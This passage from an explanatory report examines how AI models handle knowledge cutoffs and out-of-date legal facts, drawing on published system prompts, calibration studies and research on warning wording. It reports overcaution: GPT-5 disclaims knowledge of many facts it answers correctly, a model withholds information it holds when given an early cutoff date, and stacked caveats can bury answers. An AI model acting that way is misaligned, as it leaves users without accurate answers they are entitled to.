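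Anthropic has also used a system prompt to tell a model about a single later event. The November prompt contains a short notice about the US export controls that made the company suspend two of its models for almost three weeks in June 2026. The notice gives the dates, links to a statement, and says that Claude knows about these events only from the notice. It also tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search. A developer could write a similar notice about the Myanmar judgment, which would fix the bad answer in the first row of the genocide table with very little effort. But people may ask why one conflict has a notice and others don't, and someone has to keep the notice up to date. Notices would work best for final judgments, which don't need updating.

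According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes the instructions it gives Claude in some chats with web search turned off, but not those for chats with search turned on. Outsiders therefore can't read what it tells Claude about wording an answer after a search. The system prompts also don't apply to products that businesses build on Claude through its programming interface. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts closely, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the ones for Claude Code or Cowork either.

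Google's *Prompt design strategies* suggests that developers using Gemini 3 Flash tell the model that the year is 2026, that it must use the supplied date in its searches, and that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. This is useful, but it doesn't cover how to word an answer, and developers may not follow it.

Google also suggests keeping a model close to the documents it receives by telling it to treat any fact that is not in them as "completely untruthful". This could produce wrong answers to legal questions. If the only document were an article from before 19 November 2026, the model would have to treat the Myanmar judgment as false, even if it had learned about the judgment in training.

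A wrong statement about a model's knowledge cutoff can also do harm. Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* (roughly, "Studying the prompts of Grok and Claude") reproduces what it presents as the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3, which describes the model's knowledge as "continuously updated" with no strict cutoff. This is a third party's copy, so xAI's real wording may have differed. But a model given such an instruction would have no reason to warn users that its answer about a warrant was old.

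### Do models know which of their answers are out of date?

Models can tell only roughly which facts they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested models on financial facts, asking them to pick an answer together with a claim either to know it or to be guessing. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts. When asked separately for only the answer, it was right on 95% of the facts it had claimed to know, but also on 61% of those it had called guesses. Random guessing would have scored about 27%.

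GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of almost every fact from after its knowledge cutoff, so it rarely presented a guess about a recent event as fact. But it also disclaimed knowledge of 46% of earlier facts, even though it answered three-quarters of those correctly. A user who was told "I don't know" therefore couldn't tell whether the fact came from before or after the cutoff.

The gap between what models knew and what they claimed to know also depended on the type of fact. GPT-5 answered 59% of stock-price questions correctly but claimed to know only 5% of the answers. All four leading models judged their knowledge much more accurately for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. A court ruling is more like a rate decision than a share price, since a public body announces it on a known day and there are only a few possible outcomes. Models may therefore judge their knowledge of major rulings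 better than the headline figures suggest, but the study covered only multiple-choice questions about American financial facts.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 3,511 questions about heads of government, football coaches, company chairs and owners, then tried to pick out the facts that had changed since each model's training. One of the models, Llama 2, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, years after he had left. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on signs that an answer was incorrect had a 49% to 57% chance of ranking a randomly chosen changed fact above an unchanged one, compared with 50% for guessing.

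A model trained on thousands of articles naming Tuchel as the club's coach can be expected to give that answer confidently, even if he has since left. The same applies to the claim that "the ICJ has never held a state responsible for committing genocide". Asking a model "Are you sure?" therefore won't reliably expose an outdated answer.

A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did much better, scoring 0.83 to 0.95. The changes happened after training, so it presumably picked up signs that an answer was likely to have expired. Elbadry and colleagues report that a model can use this signal to decide when to search, with similar accuracy and fewer searches. But the models had cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, ordinary users can't see a model's internal activity, and nobody appears to have tried the method on court cases.

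The cutoff date a developer gives a model can also change which events it will give information about. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, GPT-4o gave information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 when the researchers told it that its cutoff was in that month. It otherwise responded that it had no information about anything from that month onwards. If a developer put too early a date in the prompt, the model might withhold a ruling that was in its training data.

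### When do warnings help, and when are there too many?

Some evidence suggests that warnings help, although none of it is about outdated law. In an experiment published in 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed 404 people a fictional AI search engine's answers to medical questions. Answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), found that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were. Wording that matched the model's actual confidence reduced this overestimation, while longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

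A warning that an answer may be out of date is informative only if the model sometimes leaves it out. GPT-5 gives the warning on all questions about events after its cutoff and on 46% of the rest. If a quarter of a user's questions are about later events, a warning raises the chance that the question is about one of them from 25% to 42%. If the model gave the warning every time, the chance would stay at 25%.

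Published instructions can easily lead a model to give several warnings at once. Under its November prompt, Claude should note that it isn't a lawyer when it answers legal questions, warn that its information may be outdated, and suggest web search. Anthropic's example for the lawyer note is a financial decision, so the company probably has personal advice in mind. The note would be useless in an answer to "Has the ICJ ever found that a state committed genocide?" Here it is better to follow another instruction in the same prompt, under which Claude should keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer.

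There is a good argument for always dating the status of a warrant, because leaving out a warning can do more harm than adding an unnecessary one. An unnecessary warning wastes a few seconds, while a missing one could lead a journalist to publish that a warrant is in force after judges have withdrawn it. The argument is weaker for putting a warning on every answer, because readers who keep seeing the same sentence will probably stop reading it, even when it matters.

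Warning that an answer may change can also mislead. "This ruling could still be overturned" is true of an ICC conviction that is open to appeal but false of an ICJ judgment. A model could be unfair if it added "but this may change" only to findings against one side. A developer can test for this by asking the model about parallel cases, such as the warrants for Netanyahu and Putin, and comparing the warnings. The warnings should differ only where the legal situations do, for instance because Israel has a challenge to jurisdiction pending.
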